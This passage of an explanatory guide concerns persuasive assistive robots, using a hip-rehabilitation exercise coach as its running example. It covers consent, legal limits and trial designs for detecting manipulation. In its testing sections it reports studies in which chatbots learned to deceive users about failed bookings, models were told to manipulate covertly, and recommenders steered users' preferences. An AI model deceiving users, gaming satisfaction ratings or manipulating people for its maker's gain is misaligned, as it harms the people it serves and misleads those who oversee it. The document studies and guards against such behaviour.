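| Information | Gives users reasons they can check | Can mislead through selection or emphasis | Use facts the physiotherapist has approved, including reasons to rest |
| Praise | Recognises effort and progress | Implies that the robot saw and judged the exercise | Praise only what the robot measured |
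| Goal reminders | Appeal to the user's own reasons | Can hold people to a goal they have dropped | Remind the user once, and regularly ask whether the goal still stands |
| Emotional display | Can get people to do more exercise | Suggests feelings the robot lacks, and may work through guilt | Keep it off unless the user asks for it |
| Claimed authority | Patients have good reason to heed professional advice | The robot has no qualifications, and people may resist its orders | Pass on the physiotherapist's actual instructions and say whose they are |

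Even a goal reminder is a persuasive technique. Salespeople also remind customers of earlier commitments, because people like to be consistent. The robot's reminder is acceptable because the user set the goal and can change it. A team also has to judge techniques in combination. Vonschallen and colleagues point out that single features of a message usually have small effects, so a reminder, some praise and a hint of disappointment may each look harmless but together put real pressure on a patient.

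### A coach trained by a fitness instructor

A robot needs to know when to use each permitted technique. A joke that helps one runner can irritate another, and telling someone to speed up can be dangerous. *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot Deployment* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020) describes how a fitness instructor taught a Pepper robot to make these judgements during real exercise sessions. The robot led people through Couch to 5km, a British National Health Service programme that takes beginners from short runs to 30 minutes of running in nine weeks, with three sessions a week.

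The instructor first helped design the robot in six meetings totalling 12.5 hours. He and the researchers decided what it could do, such as praise the runner, report the time left or tell a joke, and that it could do so in a positive, challenging or sympathetic style. They also chose what it should take into account, including the runner's speed, heart rate, stage in the programme and scores on a personality questionnaire.

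During training, the instructor stood in the gym with a tablet. He could tell the robot what to do, and the robot's software could suggest an action for him to accept or refuse. The software stored each action with the situation and a reward. The reward was 1 if the instructor had chosen or accepted the action, −1 if he had refused it, and 0 if he let the suggestion time out, in which case the robot carried it out anyway.

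To choose its next action, the software looked up the most similar past situation for each option and multiplied the similarity by the reward. Suppose a runner is slowing down near the end of a run. The closest example of a challenging remark has a similarity of 0.90, and the instructor accepted it, so that option scores 0.90. The closest example of a sympathetic remark has a similarity of 0.95, but the instructor refused it, so that option scores −0.95. The software would suggest the challenging remark if 0.90 was above its threshold.

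Ten people took part, and one dropped out. The researchers compared the trained robot with one that followed fixed rules, which the same instructor had helped write. He left jokes and "speed up" out of the rules because he could not say in general when they would be appropriate, or considered them too risky. Towards the end of the 11-week study, the trained robot led 28 sessions with nine runners without any intervention. In the thesis *Expert-Informed Design and Automation of Persuasive, Socially Assistive Robots*, Winkle (2020) reports 32 such sessions, after 151 training sessions.

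When acting on its own, the robot used much the same mix of actions as it had under supervision. The instructor had identified two runners as needing different support. The rule-based robot treated them almost identically, but this robot treated them differently. One runner thought its feedback had become more accurate, for example in telling them to slow down when they were really tired.

But the robot never learned when to keep quiet. Its software assessed the situation twice a second and made a suggestion every time. The researchers had limited it to one action every ten seconds, and had to raise the interval to thirty before they let it run on its own. They suspect that the learning method was too simple and that they had not properly represented doing nothing as an option. A developer should set limits on frequency in code that the learning software can't change, instead of expecting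 the robot to learn restraint from examples.

This training has an advantage for a persuasive robot because the reward comes from the instructor's approval, not the runner's compliance or satisfaction, so the software isn't rewarded for making the runner easier to please. The software can still copy an instructor's bad habits. The results show that it imitated the instructor, but they don't show that people ran more because of it, and the study had no group that trained without a robot.

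It also takes a lot of a professional's time. The 151 training sessions average about 15 per runner. At the same rate, a physiotherapist would have to supervise about 15 of the hip patient's 84 evenings, although a robot that had already learned from other patients might need fewer.

### What a generative robot may know

Winkle and colleagues' robot selected its lines from a written list, so the instructor could read everything it might say. Nobody can do that with a generative robot, because a language model produces its words by probability and can give different replies to the same instructions. A developer can instruct it not to use guilt, but that instruction is only one of many influences on its replies, and Vonschallen and colleagues' earlier pilot showed that a model can fail to follow instructions about how hard to press.

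Vonschallen and colleagues propose controlling the information available to the model. Some of it comes from training, and developers can change this only by altering the training data or training the model further. The rest comes during use from the model's instructions, the conversation or a database it can search. Developers can keep much of this second kind from the model. For example, if the model has no information that a patient is lonely, it can't base an argument on their loneliness.

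In Vonschallen and colleagues' experiment, a chat agent made more personal arguments when it had information about the user, and more accurate ones when it had information about the topic. These results support restricting what an agent knows about the user but not what it knows about the topic, although Vonschallen and colleagues suggest that restricting both may help prevent manipulation. Restricting a coach's knowledge of hip operations would make it more dangerous without usefully reducing manipulation.

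Some knowledge about the user is also necessary for safety. The exercise coach needs the date of the operation, the prescribed exercises, tonight's pain level and the user's goal, but not a personality score, a guess about the user's mood, a record of which arguments worked before, or the maker's sales targets. The software can keep the dated records of what the user wanted on the first day in a separate file and use them to check for changes, without passing them to the language model as material for arguments.

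Vonschallen and colleagues also suggest telling the model about its limits, so that it will decline to give medical advice outside its competence. This is sensible, but it works only if the model follows the instruction.

Restricting what the coach stores is not enough, because people also reveal a lot in conversation. A patient who says "I hate letting people down" has revealed which kind of appeal might work. Such remarks can be deleted after each session so that the coach doesn't build up a record of the patient's weaknesses, but it can still use them before then. Ordinary code should therefore control the most important decisions. For example, the language model could explain tonight's session, while separate software chooses the session, limits the number of reminders and blocks any offer of a paid service that the user has not asked about.

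However, a coach that knows less about a patient will sometimes fail to talk them into a session they would have been glad to do.

### What the robot discloses

In the cognitive-training example, the robot explains why it makes each recommendation. Andriella and colleagues want explanations to be available on demand and to cover what the robot has inferred, not only what it has recorded. A patient might let a robot coach film their exercises without realising that its software could estimate their mood from the film. Andriella and colleagues also want the robot to show when it is recording, because people may forget a consent form they signed weeks earlier.

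A useful explanation from the exercise coach is short and gives the real reason, such as "I'm suggesting the easy session because you said your hip hurt." If the coach actually chose the easy session because easy sessions get better ratings, any other explanation would be a lie, and a long technical account would obscure the reason. A generative coach is especially likely to give a false reason, because a language model can produce a plausible one that had nothing to do with the choice. The software that chose the session should therefore supply the reason, and the language model should only phrase it.

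Even full disclosure may not lead to informed consent. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that social robots make such consent difficult for everyone, including competent adults. Consent in medicine requires patients to understand what they are agreeing to, so telling a patient about a "tissue removal" is not enough if they don't realise that they will lose a whole organ.

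A social robot is hard to understand because its appearance gives a false idea of what it can do. It can close its eyes but keep watching through a camera elsewhere on its body, or look attentive when it is only tracking a face. Berzuk and colleagues add that an explanation may not correct these impressions, because people respond socially to lifelike movement even when they know better, much as they grow attached to characters in films.

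A robot can also make refusing harder. Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot pressed people to continue a tedious task. The researchers had told them they could quit at any time, but nearly half obeyed the robot. Some obeyed because they thought it was too limited to understand an objection. People can therefore comply with a robot both because they treat it as a person and because they see it as a machine.

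Berzuk and colleagues recommend making robots' looks match their abilities more closely and avoiding designs that weaken people's ability to decide whether to use the robot at all. They do not conclude that people should never use social robots.

The best reply is that consent doesn't require people to be free of feelings about what they consent to. Someone can knowingly choose to watch a film that will make them cry. Winkle and colleagues' exercise study, which predates the argument, supports this reply. Most participants either found Pepper's behaviour acceptable or did not consider it deceptive, and many explained that the robot was only following a program. The philosopher John Danaher, whose work Berzuk and colleagues discuss, also considers it less serious for a robot to fake an ability it lacks than to hide one it has. For example, a robot that hides its ability to see can betray people,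 while faking that ability may make them too careful.

This reply works fairly well for a robot's pretended emotions, at least with adults who are not especially vulnerable, the only people Winkle and colleagues studied. It works less well for what the robot senses, infers and learns, because people can't discount an ability they don't know about. Danaher's distinction also has a weakness when applied to a coach, because people who overestimate a robot may trust it too much, as Berzuk and colleagues point out. For example, a hip patient who thinks the coach can see bad form may keep doing an exercise wrongly because the coach hasn't objected.

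Consent to a coach can therefore be meaningful if the maker asks for it in the right way. The physiotherapist could ask before the robot arrives, so that it can't pressure the patient. The patient would see a demonstration of what the coach can and can't detect, and would agree separately to recording, personalisation, emotional displays and sales offers. Berzuk and colleagues warn about all-or-nothing contracts, which someone who needs the product may feel obliged to sign. After a month, when the patient knows what living with the robot is like, the physiotherapist could switch it off and ask again.

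Practices approved for research aren't always a good model for commercial products. In the gym study, the researchers hid from participants when the robot began running without the instructor's control. They did this to get a fair comparison, and a university committee had approved the study. A company selling a robot coach has no comparable reason to hide such a change.

### Who can overrule the robot

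Because consent is imperfect, users must be able to change their minds easily. In the cognitive-training example, they can reject a recommendation, choose another exercise or temporarily switch off the robot's adaptation. Therapists can review and adjust the robot's decisions, and they regularly check its model of the user for errors. Developers, clinicians and carers each have defined responsibilities, and the robot keeps logs for later checks.

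These safeguards can conflict because users can delete their history on request, but logs are of little use to an auditor without it. The exercise coach could keep a minimal log of its own actions, such as "suggested easy session, reason: pain", and delete recordings and conversations. Before the user deletes anything, the coach could also offer them a copy of the goals they stated on the first day.

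People may also disagree about what the robot should do, so the team should settle in advance who controls what:

| Person | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| User | Tonight's session, reminders, emotional displays, personalisation, whether the robot is on | The physiotherapist's safety limits on what the robot suggests |
| Physiotherapist | The range of safe exercises and when to rest | The user's choice of persuasive techniques |
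| Relative | Only what the user has agreed to share | Privacy settings or permission for emotional pressure |
| Maker | Faults and security problems | The objective or persuasive techniques, without asking the user again |

The limits apply only to the robot coach's suggestions. A patient who wants a harder exercise than the physiotherapist allows can still do it at home, but the robot should not lead it.

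Andriella and colleagues recognise harder cases, such as a person with diabetes who asks a robot for one ice lolly after another. They want designers to decide beforehand, with users, clinicians and ethicists, how the robot should respond. They would also require a person's approval before the robot starts some kinds of unrequested help, such as unnecessary reminders.

Robots can talk people out of quitting, so the coach should stop the first time the user presses the stop button or asks it to, without asking why or looking disappointed. Its software should not count stops as failures, or it may learn to discourage them. A user who stops often may be in pain, so the coach should offer a call to the physiotherapist.

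### Children and people with dementia

For some users, disclosure and an off switch are not enough. Berzuk and colleagues discuss an earlier case study of a boy with autism who spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. He showed fewer autistic behaviours than in his classroom and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. The researchers took this as support for using the robot to encourage interaction, but they had observed only one child in one session. They also mentioned the risk that children might become permanently attached to a robot and prefer it to people.

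A parent can accept a contract on a child's behalf, but that doesn't help the child understand the robot. Children sometimes tell robots secrets they would not tell an adult, and may not realise that the robot can pass them on. A robot for children should explain in simple words who will hear what they say, and its maker should store as little of it as possible. Andriella and colleagues add that unpredictable behaviour can distress some autistic children. A robot that needs to try new activities should introduce them gradually, with a carer or clinician involved.

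Designers can look for such problems before they build anything. Robohub's *RoboTED* (2020) presents ethical risk assessment, which extends the usual engineering search for safety hazards to ethical ones, and applies it to a robot teddy bear. According to Winkle and colleagues, the assessment identified addiction, deception and excessive trust among the risks of making the bear lifelike. A child's normally harmless fondness for a teddy bear becomes a risk when the bear can use it to change what the child does.

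People with dementia may forget what they agreed to, so others have to watch for problems too. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot of a Pepper robot for people with mild cognitive impairment, which involved 11 older adults and nine family care partners. Including relatives is a sensible precaution because they may notice problems that the older person doesn't mention.

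If a person can no longer give lasting consent, the robot can ask for consent at the start of each session and treat any refusal or sign of distress as final for that day. A relative could rule out techniques but should not be able to approve ones that depend on confusion, such as letting the person believe that the robot is a living friend. These restrictions will sometimes make a person miss a useful session, but that is less harmful than permitting a robot to exploit their failing memory.

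### Taking away a robot someone relies on

Taking a robot away can also harm its user. Andriella and colleagues mention an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. They also warn that someone who has let a robot make decisions for them may suddenly lose confidence or ability without it. Designers therefore need to plan for the robot's removal from the start.

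Berzuk and colleagues give the example of Replika, an AI companion chatbot. In 2023, the company behind it removed its ability to have erotic conversations. Users were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for people who had been using Replika before the change. The case shows that a software update can take away something people depend on, even when they still have the product. People might miss a physical robot even more, but this case isn't evidence of that.

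The exercise coach's work ends after twelve weeks, and it could prepare the patient for this by gradually leading fewer sessions. It might lead one every evening for eight weeks, then five a week for two weeks, three in week eleven and one in week twelve. The patient would choose and do the exercises alone on the other 14 evenings. If they stop exercising on those evenings, the physiotherapist can help while the robot is still there.

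At the end of the programme, the patient could keep a printed plan and a copy of their records, and the maker would delete its model of them. The maker should not reuse that model for another patient, because it reflects one person at one time. The robot should also not ask to stay. If the maker goes out of business or shuts down its servers early, a basic version that works without the internet would at least let the patient finish the programme.

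### Legal limits in December 2026

In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban on manipulation covers a robot's software if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
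2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to be.

A second ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. This ban is more relevant to children and people with dementia, and it applies even if the system doesn't use manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5 also bans systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, which limits what a tutoring robot may do.

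According to the Act's recitals, which help to interpret its articles, these bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards. Article 5 is therefore unlikely to prohibit a robot exercise coach that is honest with its users, though a maker could not avoid the ban on a dishonest one merely by calling it therapy.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It also accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training even if its maker didn't intend it, so good intentions alone would not protect the coach's maker.

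It is less clear whether Article 5 would cover a coach that steers its user towards easy sessions. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the Act for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. They argued that a system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later, outside the reach of the law. They proposed an explicit ban on purposefully and materially distorting preferences. Legislators did not adopt it, and the final text still refers to behaviour.

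The objection identifies a real gap, though the word "behaviour" is only part of it. By week six, the hip patient may choose the easy session with full information and sincerely prefer it. A regulator would have to show that the coach had impaired the patient's ability to make an informed decision weeks earlier, that the patient would otherwise have chosen differently, and that a slower recovery counts as significant harm. Adding "preferences" to the Act would help with the first step but would not supply the evidence, which may exist only in the maker's early records. A broad ban would also need an exception for changes people want, such as coming to enjoy exercise.

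The final text is also narrower than the draft because legislators removed "known or predicted personality traits" from the list of vulnerabilities that systems must not exploit. To be prohibited, a coach that puts extra pressure on agreeable people would therefore have to fall under the general ban on manipulation. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it and delay other duties, so developers should check the latest consolidated text before releasing a robot.

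Consumer law covers some influence that the AI Act leaves out. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to distort a consumer's decisions about a product, and it doesn't require significant harm. When a company can foresee that a practice will particularly affect people vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the test is its effect on an average member of that group. The directive also bans directly urging children to buy things. If the coach presented its maker's paid plan as neutral medical advice, the directive would be a more obvious basis for a complaint than the AI Act. It is less suited to a choice between two free exercise sessions, because it concerns commercial decisions.

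Standards offer more practical advice but have less force. The 2016 edition of BS 8611, a voluntary British guide to the ethical design of robots, recommended that designers avoid deception and "unnecessary anthropomorphization" (humanlike features the robot doesn't need). Winkle and colleagues criticised that edition for not defining deception or explaining why it is wrong. The British Standards Institution published a revised edition in 2023. In 2017, the engineering association IEEE began a project, P7008, to write a standard on ethical nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. Makers can cite the project's drafts as guidance, but they can't claim to meet an IEEE standard on nudging until the association approves and publishes one.

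## Testing for manipulation before and after release

To comply with these laws and standards, a maker needs evidence of how its robot affects people. Most makers will already have figures on how often people use the robot, how often they do what it suggests, how satisfied they are and how well the software predicts their choices, but a manipulative robot can do well on all of these measures.

### Why the usual scores can mislead

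A robot can raise compliance by asking for less. In the 84-evening example, the user completes 87% of sessions when the coach suggests only easy ones, compared with 70% when it suggests only hard ones.

Satisfaction can rise because people don't know what happened. In one of Williams and Carroll's simulations, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error users could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. After training on these ratings, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

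Accurate predictions are also an unreliable sign of quality. In their recommender simulation, Carroll and colleagues made users with certain preferences choose less randomly than others, which made those users easier to keep engaged. A recommender therefore gained by pushing everyone towards those preferences. Andriella and colleagues point out that a user model that confirms itself can also predict well. They therefore want researchers to evaluate a robot separately from the scores its software optimises, but they also warn that research on robots may examine benefits more than risks.

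Even a direct measure of influence doesn't show whether the influence is wrongful. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes robots trained to increase or resist influence, measured by transfer entropy (roughly, how much one agent's past actions help predict another's next ones). The robots trained to increase influence were better partners when people had to collaborate with them.

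A robot can also use a wrongful technique that fails. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read a set of cards. The researchers gave the model a covert goal of moving people towards one option. They told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with one group and not to deceive people in another.

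In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it wasn't. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or actions. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. This is only a correlation, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, a developer has to measure both the robot's behaviour and its effect on users, because neither reliably predicts the other.

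### Measures of influence and what they miss

One way to measure a robot's influence is to remove the robot and see what changes. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) does this within a self-driving car's software, which predicts what another driver will do, repeats the prediction with its own car removed from the scene, and uses the difference to estimate how strongly the car and the driver affect each other.

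Both results are predictions, so the measure is only as accurate as the model that makes them. A model may predict a few seconds of traffic well enough, but a developer is unlikely to have one that can predict how a hip patient would have spent twelve weeks without a coach, so the comparison needs real patients. It also measures all of the robot's effects together, so the benefit of a nightly reminder could cancel out the harm from steering.

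Another approach measures how far people depart from their normal behaviour. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much other road users' paths would shift after an imagined event, such as a vehicle braking suddenly. It uses imagined events because real surprises are fairly rare.

Sagheb and colleagues object that not every departure from normal behaviour is meaningful, and a recovering patient's normal behaviour changes from week to week. Slow steering can also go unnoticed if the baseline shifts along with the patient's behaviour. Suppose the share of hard sessions that patients choose falls by one percentage point a week, from 62% to 50% over twelve weeks. Software that compared each week with the one before would never find a difference of more than one point.

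In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues tried to estimate how users' preferences themselves changed. Nobody can observe preferences, so they trained a neural network to estimate preferences that would predict users' actual choices under an assumed formula for how people choose.

Predictions of users' choices got worse when the researchers deliberately used a wrong formula, so a developer has some chance of noticing a bad one. But good predictions don't guarantee that the inferred preferences are correct, because quite different preferences fit the same choices when the coach's tone never varies.

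### A trial with three groups

None of these measures includes what the person wanted before the robot arrived. A trial of the exercise coach could add this by recording patients' aims first and then randomly assigning them to three groups:

1. **No robot.** Patients follow the physiotherapist's printed programme.
2. **Neutral robot.** It has the same body, voice and reminders as the product, but describes both sessions in the same even-handed words every evening, lets the patient choose, and learns nothing about them.
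3. **Adaptive robot.** This is the version the maker plans to sell.

Comparing the neutral robot with no robot shows the effect of having a talking machine in the house. Comparing the adaptive robot with the neutral one shows the effect of learning about the user, and any steering should appear in this comparison. A trial without the neutral robot could miss the steering, because the steered patient in the example still recovers slightly more than a patient with no robot.

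The neutral robot has to allow a fair comparison between the two sessions, because a maker could make its adaptive robot look harmless by comparing it with a pushy "neutral" one. Akbulut and colleagues' comparison cards deliberately favoured one option, as the model did. In the supplement experiments, the cards contained invented focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model seemed least effective there.

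The physiotherapist asks patients about their aims and meta-preferences before anyone knows which group each patient is in. In a 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month. The hip patient could say which session they want to be doing in week twelve, whether they would mind coming to prefer easy sessions, and what kinds of encouragement they would accept. An outside researcher should keep the dated answers so that the robot's maker cannot reinterpret them later.

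At the end of the programme, the patient chooses the next day's session from a printed sheet at the clinic, with no robot in the room. The person recording the choice doesn't know the patient's group. The patient then does the chosen session, so the choice has consequences. The trial should record choices at home too. If patients with the adaptive robot choose easy sessions more often than the neutral group at home but not at the clinic, the robot has probably changed what they do around it more than what they want.

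After that choice, each patient reads a full account of what their robot did, including how often it suggested each session and what its software earned points for. Akbulut and colleagues quizzed participants on the explanation at the end of their experiments to check that they had understood it, and a trial of the coach should do the same before asking patients whether they approve. The question should offer approval and disapproval equally, because people tend to say yes to researchers' questions.

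Patients may also approve of the steering because it changed them. Researchers could give the same account to patients who had the neutral robot and ask whether they would have approved of the steering. If 80% of the steered patients approve but only 30% of the others do, the steering may have caused the approval. The steered patients might instead have learned something from experience, so the gap is a reason to interview them before drawing a conclusion.

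Finally, researchers give patients the same choice again one month and three months after the robot has gone, and check how much they exercise alone. Andriella and colleagues recommend measuring independence, confidence and retained skills over time, since these can decline while compliance looks good.

| Patients with the adaptive robot, compared with the neutral group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
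| Choose hard sessions more often, as they had hoped to, and approve after disclosure | Assistance |
| Choose hard sessions less often, against their first-day aims, and disapprove after disclosure | Manipulation, unless something else about the adaptive robot explains the change |
| Choose hard sessions less often, against their first-day aims, but approve | Unclear, because the robot may have changed the standard they judge it by |
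| Choose hard sessions about equally often | A small effect, or effects that differ between patients |

The trial exposes some patients to steering that its organisers suspect is harmful. The physiotherapist therefore needs the power to move a patient to the printed programme if their recovery falls behind.

### How many patients the trial needs

In the earlier example, a patient whom the coach had not influenced chose the hard session 62% of the time. Suppose the adaptive robot reduces this to 50%, which would make the average patient indifferent between the two sessions. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If each patient makes one choice, the number needed in each group is

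*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.62 − 0.50)² ≈ 265

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to the 80% power. The next bracket measures how much individual choices vary, and the last term is the size of the fall. Because the fall is squared, detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many people.

Three groups of 265 come to 795 patients, and some will leave. If a third drop out, as they did in the cardiac trial, the organisers will have to recruit about 400 per group. They should also ask people why they left, because patients who resent being steered may be the first to leave.

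Studies of persuasive robots are usually much smaller. Vonschallen and colleagues' pilot had four people for each of three versions of Pepper, which they say was too few for statistical conclusions. Sagheb and colleagues' experiments had between 10 and 45 participants, and the cardiac trial had 30. With 15 people per group, a trial would detect the fall from 62% to 50% only about one time in ten, so a maker would learn almost nothing from a finding of "no significant difference". Akbulut and colleagues averaged roughly 370 people per group in each of their nine experiments, but each participant needed only a chat window, not a robot.

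The trial would need fewer patients if each one made several choices. With seven choices per patient, and a correlation of 0.5 between one patient's choices, it would need about 152 patients per group. Each further choice would reduce that number by less, and it could never fall below about 133, because extra choices by the same patient don't show how other patients differ.

Even with 152 people per group, the trial needs 304 robots for twelve weeks. A company with 100 robots could run it in four rounds over about a year. That is expensive, but the company presumably plans to sell the coach to far more than 304 people.

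### Retraining the robot without the maker's gain

The trial can show that the adaptive robot steers people, but not why. To look for the cause, a developer can retrain the software without the part of its objective that represents the maker's commercial interest, then compare how the two versions treat the same simulated patients. This test is inferred from the definitions of incentives and manipulation and is not an established method.

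Suppose the coach's objective is a recovery score plus twice the maker's points. A completed hard session adds 1 to the recovery score, and an easy one adds a half.

| Objective | Only hard sessions | Only easy sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery plus twice the maker's points | 176.4 | 182.0 |
| Recovery alone | 58.8 | 36.4 |

The coach steers its user to easy sessions when trained with the full objective, but suggests hard ones when the maker's points are removed, so those points caused the steering. The developer should train several copies of each version, because two training runs with the same objective can produce different behaviour.

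The earlier test of intent changes the facts instead of the objective. A test like this could show that the coach plans around its influence on the patient, but not who benefits from the plan.

The coach passes the retraining test if both versions behave alike. Passing does not rule out manipulation, because another part of the objective may reward the same steering. Suppose the maker had also added a commission on sales, and its engineers removed only that. The points for satisfied users would remain, and on their own they favour easy sessions by 72.8 to 58.8, so both versions would steer the patient and the coach would pass.

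Manipulation may also come from sources other than a system's objective. Carroll and colleagues note that language models can learn it by imitating human writing. They also warn that when a company repeatedly retrains and adjusts a system, the system may come to favour whatever raises profits, even if no single objective includes profit. Influence can also be wrongful when the influencer gains nothing from it, as when a coach lies to a patient for the patient's own good.

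Failing the test doesn't prove manipulation either. A coach might mention its maker's paid plan only because of the commercial term, yet describe the plan honestly to someone who needs it.

### People whom the averages hide

A coach that manipulates only a few people can pass a trial that looks at averages. In Williams and Carroll's simulations, the vulnerable users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and the trained model responded to these cues. If 2% of hip patients were similarly vulnerable, a generative coach could persuade all of them to give up hard sessions completely and still pass such a trial.

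A group of 265 would include about five such patients. The group's average would fall from 62% to 60.8%, and detecting that drop would take about 24,000 people per group.

Standard tests of language models may not detect manipulation. Williams and Carroll tested their models for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The manipulative models often scored no worse than they had before learning to manipulate. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been falsely reassured.

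Developers therefore have to look for these users deliberately. Before the trial, they can write pairs of simulated patients with the same hip condition, pain and request, but make one of them lonely or dependent on the coach. The coach might reasonably suggest that a lonely patient exercise with a friend, but there is no good reason for it to give that patient easier sessions or more sales offers.

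Before the trial, the team should choose a few subgroups, such as patients who live alone, and recruit enough people from each. If each person makes one choice, detecting the same fall within a subgroup requires about 265 of its members in each trial group. Searching twenty subgroups afterwards is a poor substitute, because about one of them would show a difference by chance at the 5% level.

A trial in one country may not be enough either. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, results for India differed significantly from those for Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A maker that tested its coach only in Britain would know little about how it affected patients in India.

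### Watching the robot after release

A trial tests one version of the software, which the maker may update a month later. The maker could give the neutral robot to a small random share of new customers, with their consent, so that the maker always has a current comparison. Clinics could repeat the printed choice at routine appointments and compare the answers with patients' first-day aims.

Logs let an investigator find out what changed. For each suggestion, the coach should record the options it considered, the score its software gave each one, and the version of the objective in use. A language model's explanation of its reasons is weaker evidence than these logs. When Williams and Carroll had their trained models reason in hidden text before answering, the reasoning was heavily slanted towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded.

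Conversations are harder to monitor. Vonschallen and colleagues recorded and transcribed their robot's conversations, and two researchers coded the transcripts by hand. Hand coding is practical for twelve people but not for thousands of homes. Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to count manipulative techniques, after checking it against human judgements of 499 replies. They applied it only to the policy conversations because they had not validated it for the other topics. A maker would have to repeat that check with conversations about exercise and pain. The robot could do the counting itself before deleting the conversation, so that only the totals leave the house.

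Outsiders should examine the evidence too, because a maker has little reason to publish proof that its product manipulates people. Carroll and colleagues describe independent researchers' difficulty getting access to recommender systems. Twitter published parts of its algorithm, but not the trained model, which researchers would most need in order to check for manipulation. An auditor of the coach would need its objective, training data, trained software and logs, and permission to run the retraining test. The contract should let the auditor publish the results, whatever they are.

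The maker and the auditor should agree before release on what would stop the deployment. For the exercise coach, any of these would be a good reason:

- Patients with the adaptive robot choose hard sessions at the clinic less often than the neutral group, by more than an agreed margin and against their first-day aims.
- Satisfaction or compliance rises while patients' walking improves more slowly than in the neutral group.
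- Many patients say, after full disclosure, that they would not have agreed to what the coach did.
- The coach gives lonely or dependent patients different advice without a clinical reason.
- The coach keeps pressing someone who has reported pain or asked it to stop.
- Logs are missing, or don't match what patients remember.

The last two should need only one confirmed case. The others depend on statistics, and a company that checks them every month will sometimes get a false alarm by chance. Ten checks of a growing set of data, each at the 5% level, give roughly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. The company can use a stricter level for each check, but it should not wait for certainty, because pausing the adaptive software harms a patient much less than weeks of steering would.

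The maker can stop without taking the robots away from patients who rely on them. It can switch every robot to the neutral version the same day, tell patients and their physiotherapists why, and leave the adaptive software off until the auditor has found the cause.
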